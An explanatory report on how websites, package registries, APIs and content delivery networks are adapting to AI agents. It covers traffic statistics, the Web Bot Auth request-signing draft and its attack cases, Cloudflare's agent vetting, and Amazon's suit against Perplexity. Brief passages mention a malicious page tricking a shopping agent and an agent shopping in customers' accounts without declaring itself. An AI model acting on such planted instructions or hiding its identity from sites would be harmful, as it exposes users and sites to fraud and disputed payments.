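# How registries, APIs, app stores and websites are adapting to AI agents as their main users

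## How automated requests became the majority

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal set by a person or organisation, choosing its own sequence of actions. Many of those actions are requests to services that someone else runs. An agent shopping for shoes opens shop pages, one writing a program downloads free software and reads manuals, and one managing savings sends orders to a broker. The people who built these services designed them for human visitors and a modest amount of automation, and they are now working out how to treat agents.

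A bot is any automated client of a web service, so an agent is one kind of bot. A bot's operator is the company or person that runs it and is responsible for its traffic. An agent's user is the person or organisation it acts for, and is often not the operator. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT to compare prices, that person is the user and OpenAI is the operator.

### Services that many parties share

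A package registry is a public store from which programs fetch reusable software. JavaScript has npm, Python has PyPI and Java has Maven Central. Few developers now write a program from scratch. They list the packages they need, and an installer fetches those along with every package they depend on, sometimes hundreds for one modest application. An outage at a registry therefore halts work at companies that have never dealt with its operators, and a harmful package spreads the same way as a useful one.

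An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another. For example, an online shop that takes cards sends a request to a payment company such as Stripe and gets back an approval or a refusal. Other businesses build whole products on APIs. The American broker Alpaca, whose API lets programs trade shares, counts over 10 million brokerage accounts at hundreds of financial firms in more than 40 countries. When such a company changes who may call its API, or how often, the change also affects people who have never heard of the company.

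Apple and Google run app stores, where they review the apps that developers submit, deliver them to phones and take a cut of many sales. The App Store is the only ordinary way for most iPhone owners to install apps, so a developer Apple rejects loses nearly all of those customers, and the owners rely on Apple's reviewers to keep harmful apps out.

A content delivery network keeps copies of a website's pages in data centres around the world and serves each visitor from a nearby one. Visitors reach the network before the site, so the network's owner can block attacks and sort bots from people for the site. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly all sell this service. One company may use the same filter to decide what counts as a bot for both a bank and a hobbyist's blog.

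A single task can involve several of these services. For example, the broker Alpaca publishes a connector on the PyPI registry that lets AI assistants trade through its API. The connector follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common convention for linking AI models to outside tools. Before a user's assistant can buy shares this way, an installer downloads the connector from PyPI. The assistant may then look up news about the company, and some of those pages will probably come from a content delivery network. Finally, it sends the order to Alpaca's API.

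### How services told clients apart before agents

Owners of shared services have always wanted to know who is sending requests, at least to keep out spam and thieves testing stolen card numbers. They had a few ways to check, but none was strong.

Nearly every web client sends a user-agent string with each request, a line of text meant to identify the client. The term long predates AI agents and is unrelated to them. Google's search crawler sends a string containing "Googlebot", and the Chrome browser sends one containing "Chrome". Any client can copy any string, so a programmer can pass a scraper off as Chrome with one line of code.

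Network addresses are harder to fake, because a site sends its reply to the address the request came from. A site can block an address with a bad record, or treat traffic from commercial data centres with suspicion. But an address only identifies a connection, and a whole office or mobile network may share the same address. Anyone can also rent thousands of addresses, including those of home connections.

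A site's owner can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that all bots, or a bot of a given name, should leave alone. The Dutch engineer Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994. Honest operators comply, but the file can't block bots whose operators ignore it. Newer codes of conduct are also voluntary. Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles*, for example, calls on AI bots not to flood sites with traffic or deceive them.

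Companies with APIs issue keys, long secret strings that a customer's program sends with every request. A key is much better evidence of a request's source than a user-agent string, since a stranger cannot guess it. However, it identifies only the account, not the person or program using it. Alpaca tells new customers to generate keys and use them to authenticate their AI tool. The tool's orders can then carry the same key as orders from the customer's own program.

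Human-verification tests, or CAPTCHAs, require visitors to read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights in photographs. Spammers once paid people in low-wage countries to solve these puzzles, but AI models can now read the images well. Many sites have moved to tests that run in the background and check how visitors move the mouse or type.

Several other checks also assume that the visitor is a person. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* lists some of them: sites end idle sessions because people walk away from their desks, cap request rates at about the speed a person can click, and raise an alarm when one account appears on two continents within an hour. An agent on rented machines can set off that alarm while doing legitimate work. Gradient invests in companies that build browser agents, so it has an interest in calling these checks obsolete, but it describes them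 fairly.

Cloudflare (2026), which sells bot detection, concedes that what the industry calls "human detection" picks up the patterns people make with keyboards, screens and browsers, and that those patterns have shifted. Its examples include a chief executive whose browser summarises the news, a fan who automates a midnight ticket purchase and a blind person who uses a screen reader. Site owners usually want to protect data or prevent abuse, and knowing whether a client is human is not enough to do either, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans".

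Engineers have since proposed stronger proof of identity, mainly requests that carry the operator's cryptographic signature. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* presents these signed requests as the end of "spoofed user agents".

### Four kinds of automated client

Much of the confusion over traffic figures comes from using one word for very different programs. The examples in the table are a shoe shop and a software registry.

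| Client | What sets it going | Example request | What the service receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Its operator's schedule | A search engine's crawler fetches every product page of the shop, and comes back days later to look for changes | A data-centre address and, if the operator is honest, the crawler's name |
| Build system | A developer's change to a program | A company's test server fetches the same 200 packages from PyPI for the tenth time that day | A data-centre address and the name of a standard installer |
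| Cloud-hosted agent | A user's request to an AI service | A chatbot opens the shop's page for running shoes because a user asked for a pair under $100 | The operator's connection, with nothing that shows who the user is |
| Local agent | A user's request, on the user's own device | An agent in the user's browser, already signed in to the shop, puts the shoes in the basket | The user's home address, ordinary browser and account |

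Crawlers and build systems have been around for a long time, and only their owners decide what they do. *The age of agents*, an August 2025 Cloudflare post by Lee, identifies what is new about agents as the ability of individual users to direct bots too. One operator's connection may carry a request from a shopper and, a second later, one from someone testing stolen cards, so a request isn't necessarily trustworthy just because its operator is.

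Local agents are hard to identify because their requests are, in most technical respects, the user's own. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), a note from a firm that sells investment data, estimates that browser-based agents make up about 71% of observed agent traffic. Many operators run those browsers in their own data centres, and the estimate omits agents that were mistaken for people, so it doesn't measure how much agent traffic is local.

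### What Cloudflare counted in June 2026

On June 3, 2026, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced on X that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". He had first predicted this for the end of 2027, then for early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* gave the split as 57.5% automated and 42.5% human. Other outlets reported an automated share of 57.2% or 57.4%, and IBM's *The web's top user?* later reported 57.6%. All these figures come from the same live counter on Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics site, read at different times.

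The reports differ more seriously on what the counter measures. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) describes the figure as a share of "all web traffic". Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) states more exactly that it covers requests for HTML content. When a person opens a web page, the browser first requests the HTML document, which holds the text and structure, and then requests pictures, fonts and scripts, often dozens of files. Many bots request only the document. Counting only document requests is a reasonable way to approximate page views, but it gives bots a larger share than they would have among all requests.

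The same distinction affects how sudden the change looks. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) noted that bots had made up 30% of web traffic nine months earlier. Taken at face value, the two figures mean bots went from about 0.43 requests per human request to about 1.35, a threefold rise in nine months. But FlowingData wrote of "web traffic" rather than pages, so part of the rise may come from comparing shares of different totals.

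Cloudflare can count only the traffic that passes through its own network, which the company has for some years said serves about a fifth of all websites. *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows* (intuitivefred888, 2026), a blog's copy of a news report, describes the coverage more narrowly, as "a selection of websites" that Cloudflare hosts. Cloudflare's customers are also not a random sample of the web, since some sites become customers because they have trouble with bots.

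Other sources date the crossover differently. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the French security company Thales places it in 2023 and puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2026. SiliconANGLE says search crawlers and site-monitoring tools outnumbered people more than a decade ago. Rudy Yang, who wrote PitchBook's note, told Osmonbekov that no standard measure exists because no provider has access to activity across the entire web. Prince called his own data "a bit messy". This evidence makes the claim "for the first time" doubtful. It is much safer to say that bots now make more than half of page requests on a large part of the web, because two companies with different customers both find this.

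Country figures for automated requests reflect where the machines are, so someone in Laos who uses a cloud-hosted agent probably adds to another country's bot count. Hello Partner lists Gibraltar at 92.8% automated, Singapore at 76.3%, Iran at 75.5% and Ireland at 72.4%, while SiliconANGLE reports that people make 80.8% of requests from Cuba and 84.7% from Laos. Ireland and Singapore have far more data centres than their populations would suggest, and Gibraltar has so few residents that a small number of servers can make more requests than they do. Iran fits this explanation less well.

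Automated requests can also outnumber human ones on a site where most visitors are people. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a person who might look at four or five shops before buying shoes, while a chatbot given the same task might search up to 5,000 sites. The 5,000 figure is more an illustration than a measurement, but even at a tenth of that ratio, a small minority of shoppers using agents could produce most of a shop's page requests.

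### How many of the bots are agents

Prince's post was about bots as a whole, and it attributed the crossover to growing agent traffic. SiliconANGLE put agents in its headline and described the whole 57.4% as "agentic bots", which is how many readers will have seen the figure. Cloudflare's later wording does not support that description. In November 2026, five months after the crossover, the company was still writing that agentic traffic "may eclipse" human browsing.

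*AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026), a compilation by the marketing agency Digital Applied, cites Cloudflare data for May 2026 in which AI crawlers made up 20.3% of traffic from verified bots, those whose identity Cloudflare has checked. About four-fifths of verified bot traffic therefore came from other kinds of bots, and most AI crawlers are not agents.

Traffic from agents that act on pages by clicking links and filling in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to a 2026 benchmark report cited by Osmonbekov. The report is by HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots. Growth of 7,851% is an almost 80-fold increase, but it doesn't show agents' current share of traffic without the starting amount. If agents made one in 100,000 requests a year ago, they would now make fewer than one in 1,000, assuming other traffic stayed the same. In the same report, crawlers that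 gather training data still accounted for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, which leaves at most 32.5% for agents and for scrapers, whose traffic grew 597%.

Agents made at most about 19% of page requests in mid-2026, according to a rough estimate that combines Cloudflare's and HUMAN's figures. This estimate assumes, against the evidence, that every bot Cloudflare counted was AI-driven and that everything in HUMAN's figures apart from training crawlers was an agent. The real share was probably well below that, although it was growing quickly and the mix of traffic may have changed since.

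One error, by contrast, understates the automated share. Osmonbekov points out that detection systems catch bots that declare themselves or match a known signature, while agents that drive a browser as a person would routinely go undetected. Some local agents are therefore counted in the human 42.5%. Nobody knows how many, but there would have to be a great many for agents to be the main users of the web as a whole.

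### Where agents already make most of the requests

Agents are already the main users of some services. Most of these are for software developers, who adopted agents early and work largely with text and commands.

The usual example is Stripe, where agents make 70% of the requests for API resources sent through the company's command-line interface, a tool in which a developer, or now an agent, types instructions to set up and inspect an integration. The figure comes from *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, which Banna, a Stripe product lead, wrote about a week after Prince's post. Osmonbekov describes it as 70% of the commands used to reach data through Stripe's API, which could be mistaken for 70% of the company's API traffic. Ordinary card payments reach Stripe from merchants' servers and do not pass through the command-line interface.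 Banna also reported that agent traffic to Stripe's documentation grew more than tenfold in 2025 and now makes up nearly 40% of all documentation traffic. Neither figure measures the share of payments that agents start.

The broker Alpaca has published no figure for the share of its API calls that agents make. In April 2026 it said that API usage had been growing by less than 10% a month and was now growing by roughly 30%, a rate at which usage doubles in under three months. Osmonbekov writes that monthly API calls "grew from single digits" in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026, driven by agents, which sounds as if agents made 30% of the calls. In July Alpaca added that the number of people and firms actively using its API had risen nearly fourfold in half a year. The company attributes the growth to AI, but some of it may come from people who had an AI model write them an ordinary trading program,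 which then runs with no agent involved.

MotherDuck, a company that hosts databases for analysis, examined part of its records and found that agents ran 29 times as many queries as people in a month, a gap that had been roughly doubling every month (*Agents Don’t Query Like Humans Do*, 2026). The average customer organisation had twice as many agents as human users, so each agent also ran far more queries than each person. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different AI models, classifies its customers' keys as human, mixed or agentic by their pattern of use. According to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), agentic keys accounted for 76% of the tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) that the service processed in October 2026, up from 8% a year before. Agents tend to send long requests,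 so their share of requests could be a good deal lower.

All of these companies sell to people who use agents, so they benefit from the impression that agents are everywhere. Their figures are still specific enough to believe within their limits, and other firms are also building for agents. PitchBook counted 12,594 indexed MCP servers, which are connection points built for AI models, in June 2026. Osmonbekov lists Visa, Coinbase and DoorDash among the companies that have launched command-line tools with agents in mind. She also reports that about a quarter of developers now design their APIs mainly for agents, and that over half name unauthorised access by agents as a security concern.

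Agents have therefore become the main users of some developer tools and data platforms, but the claim that they are the main users of the web as a whole is false, or at least goes well beyond the evidence. For package registries and the code host GitHub, the more pressing issue is total load, which build systems and agents both increase.

People who run, use and study these services disagree about how to respond to the change. Some want every agent to prove which operator sent it, so that a service can admit or refuse it based on its record. Others regard an agent as its user's tool, like a browser, and think a site that is open to the user should not be allowed to block the agent. A third group would cap heavy use or charge for it, regardless of who is making the requests. Some researchers think the few services that most agents must pass through could be used to monitor agents and stop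 harmful ones. Critics say these plans would let a handful of companies decide which agents get access at all.

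## The case for making agents prove who sent them

Supporters of identification argue that a site owner who cannot identify visiting clients can only admit or block whole groups, such as every address in a data centre or every client that loads pages faster than a person could. Any such rule turns away some visitors the owner would have welcomed and lets in unwelcome clients that are programmed to look like ordinary visitors.

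In September 2026, Cloudflare began blocking AI agents by default on pages that carry ads, while still letting search crawlers in, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026). The rule suits a newspaper that depends on advertising, since an agent can read an article without anyone seeing the ads. However, it also blocks agents that consumers use to compare products, and a site that earns commission on the products it reviews may want those visits. The site's owner can change the default, but can exempt a particular agent only if there is a reliable way to recognise it.

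Sites differ a great deal in which agents they want. Antipov (2026), in *Вместо посетителей — счёт за серверы*, reports that shops, travel services and booking sites welcome assistants that can bring them customers, while news sites and others that depend on ads may gain nothing from automated visits or lose money on them. On an earnings call in November 2026, Cloudflare's Matthew Prince gave the example of an agent that reads 1,000 restaurants' websites to choose one dinner, leaving 999 restaurants to pay for traffic that brought them no customer. The example is more useful for showing who pays than how much, because Prince made up the numbers and sending one menu costs a restaurant almost nothing.

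### Customers hidden behind an agent

*Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper Bryan Becker wrote for Cloudflare, makes the fullest argument for identification. It deals mainly with cloud-hosted agents that take instructions from a person, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Rijo (2026) describes the paper in detail in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

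Becker mainly argues that a cloud-hosted agent is an intermediary, so a site never sees the user. Proxies and VPNs, which relay a person's traffic through another machine, have long had the same effect. A site that distrusted VPNs could block them and ask visitors to switch them off, and it lost few customers because few people used them. Becker argues that sites lose this option once most traffic comes from agents. They then have to decide whether to trust an intermediary without knowing whom it serves.

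As Rijo notes, the paper gives no figure for agents' current share of traffic and no date by which they will be the majority. Agents probably made well under a fifth of page requests in mid-2026, so many sites can still block them without losing much traffic. The argument therefore works better as a reason to prepare than as a description of most sites today.

Agents also lack human limits that sites have always taken for granted. They don't get tired, they can work on many tasks at once, and they keep waiting through delays that would make a person give up. For example, a ticket seller that makes buyers wait in an online queue relies on some of them losing patience, but an agent can wait in 50 queues all night.

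Becker lists 14 problems that agents cause for sites and argues that the sites bear the cost of nearly all of them. The problems include purchases that customers later dispute, misused passwords, and articles that people read through an agent without visiting the site or seeing an ad.

A site can bear the loss when a buyer disputes a purchase made by an agent. When a person buys shoes directly, the shop receives their network address and details of their device, which it can give the card company as evidence if the buyer later denies placing the order. If a cloud-hosted agent places the order, the shop has only the operator's address and a record of a machine's behaviour. It may find it harder to prove who ordered the shoes, and could lose both the shoes and the payment. Checks for stolen passwords have a similar problem, because the real customer and a thief may both connect through the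 same operator's data centre.

Becker's remedy is the Intermediation Principle, under which a site's commercial relationship with its users, and the security duties of everyone involved, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A site should be able to recognise a customer who comes through an agent, serve them and hold them responsible, just as if they had come in person. It should also be able to recognise the agent and its operator, "because an Agent can do what no User could".

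This principle is more demanding than it may seem. Many people use a VPN so that sites will know less about them, and few would accept a duty to supply the details it hides. Cloudflare also sells the tools sites would use to recognise agents, so it stands to profit if the principle is accepted. That does not make its argument wrong, and people outside the bot-detection business have reached a similar view of what agents are.

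*The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) calls it naive to treat AI agents simply as users. It compares them with insurance agents, brokers and elected officials, who act for other people, often with incomplete information, and don't always do what those people would want. Social scientists call this the principal-agent problem, and societies deal with it partly by making human agents identifiable. Someone who gets a call from an estate agent can find out which firm the caller works for and complain to it, but a site that receives a request from a cloud-hosted agent often can't tell who sent it or where to complain.

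Honest operators have their own reasons to want identification. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies' agents, complains that websites can't tell a trusted agent from a malicious bot, so its customers' agents run into defences against abuse even when they are doing useful work. A good record doesn't help an operator if sites can't tell which requests come from it.

### Why addresses and passwords are not enough

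Many operators publish a list of their network addresses so that sites can recognise them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why this works poorly. An operator that rents machines from a cloud company also rents that company's addresses, which the company lists as its own. Buying a block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. This favours large companies over small ones.

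An operator could instead agree on a password with every site. This is practical for a few partners but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web. Each additional site that holds the password makes it more likely to leak and harder to change.

The draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, specifies Web Bot Auth, a way of signing requests that needs no prior contact between the operator and the site. It uses a key pair, two linked numbers generated together. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Combining the private key with a message produces a signature, a string of characters that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but there is no known practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A site can therefore check signatures but not forge them, as it could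 if it and the operator shared the same secret key.

The operator publishes its public keys in a file called a key directory. The file is normally at the same location on every operator's domain, so a site that knows the domain can find it. The site fetches the file over an encrypted connection that confirms the domain's identity. The domain then serves as the operator's name, which the site can use in its logs and rules much as it now uses network addresses and user-agent strings.

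### A signed request, line by line

Suppose someone asks a cloud-hosted agent to find running shoes, and the agent requests a page from a shop at noon UTC on December 1, 2026. The example below shortens the long random values and omits the "https" prefix that the operator's address would need in practice.

```
GET /running-shoes HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
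  "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796126400;
  expires=1796126700;keyid="kX3v...";nonce="Qm7t...";
  tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:T9wz...:
```

The first two lines appear in ordinary web requests too. GET is the method, meaning that the client wants to fetch something, and the rest gives the page and the site. The other three entries are headers that Web Bot Auth uses. (The Signature-Input header is a single line, broken up here to fit.)

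The Signature-Agent header gives the domain where the operator publishes its keys. A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig1" shows that the three headers belong together. For example, an agent could sign a request and pass it to a remote browser company, which could then add its own signature.

The Signature-Input header begins with a list, in brackets, of the parts of the request that the signature covers. Here they are the method, the site's name (the "authority"), the path of the page and the Signature-Agent header. Several parameters follow:

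| Parameter | Purpose | Status in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| created | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Required |
| expires | The time when the signature stops being valid, here five minutes later | Required |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key, so that the site can find the right key in the directory | Required |
| nonce | A random value for one use only, so that the site can spot a copied signature | Recommended |
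| tag | Always "web-bot-auth", to separate these signatures from those made for other purposes | Required |

The Signature header holds the signature itself. To produce it, the agent first writes out the covered parts in a standard form called the signature base:

```
"@method": GET
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /running-shoes
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
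  "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796126400;
  expires=1796126700;keyid="kX3v...";nonce="Qm7t...";
  tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The standard form is necessary because servers between the agent and the shop may reorder headers or change their spacing, harmless changes that would invalidate a signature on the raw request. The form's final entry repeats the contents of Signature-Input, so nobody can extend the expiry time without invalidating the signature.

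The agent signs this text with its private key and sends only the signature. The shop rebuilds the text from the request it received. If someone changed the path to "/checkout" in transit, the third line of the shop's version will be different and the signature won't match.

### How the shop checks it

The shop, or a content delivery network working for it, goes through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers and may reject the request if they are malformed.
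2. It checks the tag and can ignore signatures made for another purpose.
3. It looks for the public key with the given fingerprint among the keys it has already stored for agent.example. If the key is missing, it can fetch the operator's directory.
4. It rebuilds the signature base and checks the signature against the public key.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired and, if it keeps a record of nonces, that nobody has used this one before.

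The third step is open to attack if the shop searches its stored keys by fingerprint alone. An attacker can publish a key on its own domain and send the shop an ordinary signed request, which leads the shop to fetch the key and store it. The attacker then signs another request with the same key, but names agent.example as its operator. The shop finds the stored key, sees that the signature fits and blames agent.example for whatever the attacker does next. The real operator can't notice or prevent this, because the shop never checks agent.example's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the domain and the key together.

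Fetching directories is also risky because anyone can name any address in a request. An attacker could point the shop at an enormous file or at a machine inside the shop's own network. The draft recommends limiting the file's size, how long the shop waits for it and which addresses the shop will contact.

When a shop checks a signature, it may find it valid or invalid, or be unable to decide, perhaps because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an undecided case as neither trusted nor fake, and to fall back on their older methods of sorting bots. A site can also reply to an unsigned request by asking for a signature.

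### What a valid signature does not show

A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key that a particular domain publishes. It doesn't show who runs that domain or whether they mean well. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests that test stolen cards. If sites block that domain, its owner can register another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

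Browserbase compared Web Bot Auth to a passport and wrote that it would let the company assert its customers' "good intentions" in a cryptographically secure way. Even with a secure signature, a site would have only Browserbase's word for those intentions. A site that admits the signed traffic is trusting Browserbase to choose its customers carefully and deal with those who misbehave.

A signature also doesn't identify the user. The draft forbids operators from tying a signing key to a particular person, so that sites can't use keys to track people across the web. It leaves delegation, in which a user grants an agent limited authority, to separate work. If a remote browser adds its signature to a request that a user's agent has already signed, the added signature shows that the browser forwarded the request, but not that the agent or the user authorised the browser to act.

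Web Bot Auth therefore satisfies only part of the Intermediation Principle. The shop can identify the agent's operator, but still not the customer behind the agent. In the dispute over the shoes, the shop could usefully show that a certain company's agent placed the order, but it couldn't show that the customer had asked for it.

Even the request may be only partly protected. The draft requires the signature to cover either the site's name or the page's full address, and recommends covering more. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who obtains the signature can attach it to a request for any other page on that site until it expires. Encryption hides the signature from outsiders, but a content delivery network in front of the site sees it, and anyone who can read the site's logs may see it too.

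An agent's signature doesn't automatically cover the body of a request, which carries the contents of a form or an order. If an agent sends a broker an order for 10 shares and signs everything but the body, someone who handles the request on the way could change 10 to 1,000 and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the agent has to add a header called Content-Digest, which holds a fingerprint of the body, and sign that too. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body to protect. That is reasonable for crawlers, but a bank or broker that accepts orders from agents should require the header.

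Most web requests are unsigned, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from a person, an old crawler or an agent in the user's own browser. The draft doesn't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently, and Meunier and Major write that it gives them no grounds to do so. Any pressure on agents to identify themselves has to come from the sites, through what they allow signed and unsigned clients to do.

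### Changing keys and losing them

Operators should replace their keys from time to time, since the longer a key is in use, the more chances thieves have to steal it. To do this, an operator adds the new key to its directory before using it, keeps the old key there until it expires and then removes it. The domain stays the same, so sites continue to recognise the operator. An operator can also sign requests without naming a domain, but sites can then identify it only by its key's fingerprint and won't recognise it after it changes keys.

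A stolen key is harder to deal with, because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke one. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait. Sites keep copies of directories to avoid fetching them for every request, so a site will accept the stolen key until it refreshes its copy. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for one day. A thief could therefore pose as the operator for up to a day after the operator removed the key. A shorter limit would shorten that period but make sites fetch the directory more often.

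Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that works faster, which is true for copied signatures. The signature in the shoe example is useless after five minutes, while one with the longest lifetime they recommend, 24 hours, could be reused all day. But short lifetimes do little against a thief who has the private key and can create new signatures. Sites that accept valuable orders from agents will probably want a quicker way to learn about stolen keys than the draft provides.

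The draft also has to keep honest operators from losing their identity by accident. If sites deleted an operator's keys whenever they failed to reach its directory, an hour's outage could leave sites across the web unable to recognize any of its agents. Sites must therefore keep the keys they have when a fetch fails, and drop a key only when they reach the directory and find the key missing.

### From proposal to working group

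Cloudflare announced the proposal in May 2025, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025), one of its drafts, had already reached a second version by April 15. The proposal built on a standard for signing web messages that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, had published in February 2024. Meunier took the drafts to the IETF's group for web protocols, with a live demonstration to show that existing systems would need few changes. In October 2025 the IETF chartered a working group for Web Bot Auth.

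Meunier's August 2025 version of the design included a field for a bot's purpose in the directory, but a later version dropped it. A separate proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets an operator publish a card with its identity, its purpose and the rate of requests a site should expect. The card contains only the operator's own claims, but a site could compare them with what the operator's agents do.

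The draft of August 6, 2026 made the domain, rather than the key, the operator's main identifier and set out the rules against false attribution. It also moved the document from informational status to the standards track. The working group adopted it on September 1, when it approved the first version of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) under the group's name.

Adoption means the group has taken the text as a basis for its work. It must still agree on a final version and get it through the IETF's wider review, and details may change before then. Some companies that implemented Web Bot Auth early already need to update, because they still send the Signature-Agent header in its old form, a plain string with no label.

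Several large companies announced support for the signing standard long before its text was settled. OpenAI signs ChatGPT agent's requests with keys that it publishes on ChatGPT's domain. Amazon offers signing in AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser that developers can rent for their agents, so developers don't have to manage keys themselves. Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent, the client its agents use to browse for people, and describes this as an experiment.

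Payment companies have a particular interest in knowing who sent an agent, because they often decide who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Cloudflare (2025) announced in October that Visa, Mastercard and American Express would all use Web Bot Auth in their programmes for purchases by agents. Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, is meant to let shops use it to identify trusted agents. These announcements show that important companies want a common method, but they don't show how many purchases or page requests carry a signature.

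### How a signature becomes admission

A signature lets a site identify a client's operator, but the site still has to decide whether to let the client in. The owner of a small shop doesn't have the time or evidence to judge hundreds of operators. Cloudflare offers to do much of this vetting through two programmes, one for verified bots and one for signed agents.

Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, whose operators say openly who they are and what their bots do. The company checks these claims before listing a bot. The programme suits search crawlers better than agents, whose tasks come from their users. In August 2025, Lee announced a separate category, signed agents, for agents that users direct and that identify themselves through Web Bot Auth. The first Lee named were ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

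An operator has to apply for either status through Cloudflare's dashboard. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, the operator must comply with Cloudflare's policy and send a minimum volume of traffic. Cloudflare removes a bot from the list if its traffic stops and restores it when the traffic returns. The article calls this quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

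Once an agent is on the list, admission is mostly automatic. When the agent requests a page from one of Cloudflare's customers, Cloudflare checks the signature and matches the domain to its list. It then applies the site's rules, which may admit the agent, block it or require a further test. Cloudflare also considers the client's technical fingerprint and a score for how much it behaves like a bot. The site's owner doesn't have to know anything about key pairs, which is probably the main reason a small site would use the system.

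The programmes also supply a record of past conduct, which the signature lacks. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes BotBase, a directory that replaces the company's earlier list of good bots. It is supposed to cover all known bots and agents, including those that behave badly, and an operator that abuses sites' trust loses its verified status. The operator could still move to a new domain, but it would have to apply again and build up its traffic from nothing. Losing verified status deters abuse only if sites give verified clients better access than unknown ones.

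Site owners gained finer controls in November 2026. Antipov reports that Cloudflare's customers can now see which personal agents visit, how many requests each one sends and which parts of the site it reads. They can let an agent in everywhere, keep it off pages with ads or block it completely. The review site that lost its shopping agents in September could readmit the ones it wants. Supporters of identification want site owners to have this kind of choice.

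These controls still can't single out one abusive user when thousands of people use the same agent. If one of them tests stolen cards and the site blocks the operator, it also blocks the "honest ones who just want to order pizza", as Cloudflare puts it. Cloudflare has therefore introduced an identifier for individual accounts behind a shared agent. Rijo reports that the company has also announced a coalition to take to standards bodies the question of how agents should identify themselves and their users, but has not named its members.

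## Whether a site may turn away an agent its customer sent

Better identification makes it easier for a site to refuse agents, including those its own customers sent, so some operators would rather not identify their agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts without declaring itself. The case led to the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether such an agent breaks hacking law.

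### The agent as the customer's tool

Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, is an optional feature of its Comet browser. Perplexity compares it to Apple's Safari filling in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. Apple doesn't need the shop's permission for this, and nobody would say that Apple is the shopper. By the same reasoning, a customer who is allowed to buy a phone charger from Amazon may also choose the software that helps buy it.

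The most detailed defence of this view is EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF, an online civil liberties nonprofit, filed it with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and three other organisations in support of Perplexity. They argue that if hacking law let site owners forbid the Assistant, it would also let them forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people use. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of the Friendly Social Browser with hacking laws because their browser let people customise how they used Facebook.

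EFF also expects companies that have the power to exclude software to use it against their competitors. For more than 20 years, airlines have brought hacking claims over fare comparison and booking services. An agent that checks ten shops for a charger could likewise send Amazon's customers to other sellers.

A duty to identify agents can also do harm. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica used a program that posed as an ordinary shopper and found that Amazon was hiding the best deals from many of its customers. If the program had announced itself, Amazon could have shown it different results. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that browsers and privacy tools routinely leave out identifying strings.

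### The site's right to set conditions

Amazon regards an agent that makes purchases as a separate business, like a food delivery app or a travel agency that sells airline seats. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said such businesses should "operate openly" and respect a company's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A restaurant that doesn't want to appear on a delivery app can reasonably expect the app to remove it, even if some of its customers would like to order that way.

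Amazon also rejects the comparison with Safari. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, Amazon argues that the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper and proceeds on its own, directed by Perplexity's servers. The Assistant may choose which charger to buy, whereas Safari fills in an address the customer has already supplied. If the Assistant chooses badly, or a malicious page tricks it, Amazon may have to deal with the complaint and the disputed payment. Amazon must also keep its customers' accounts secure, and it can't judge the risk from an agent without knowing the agent is there. This is a reason for agents to identify themselves even on sites that would let them in.

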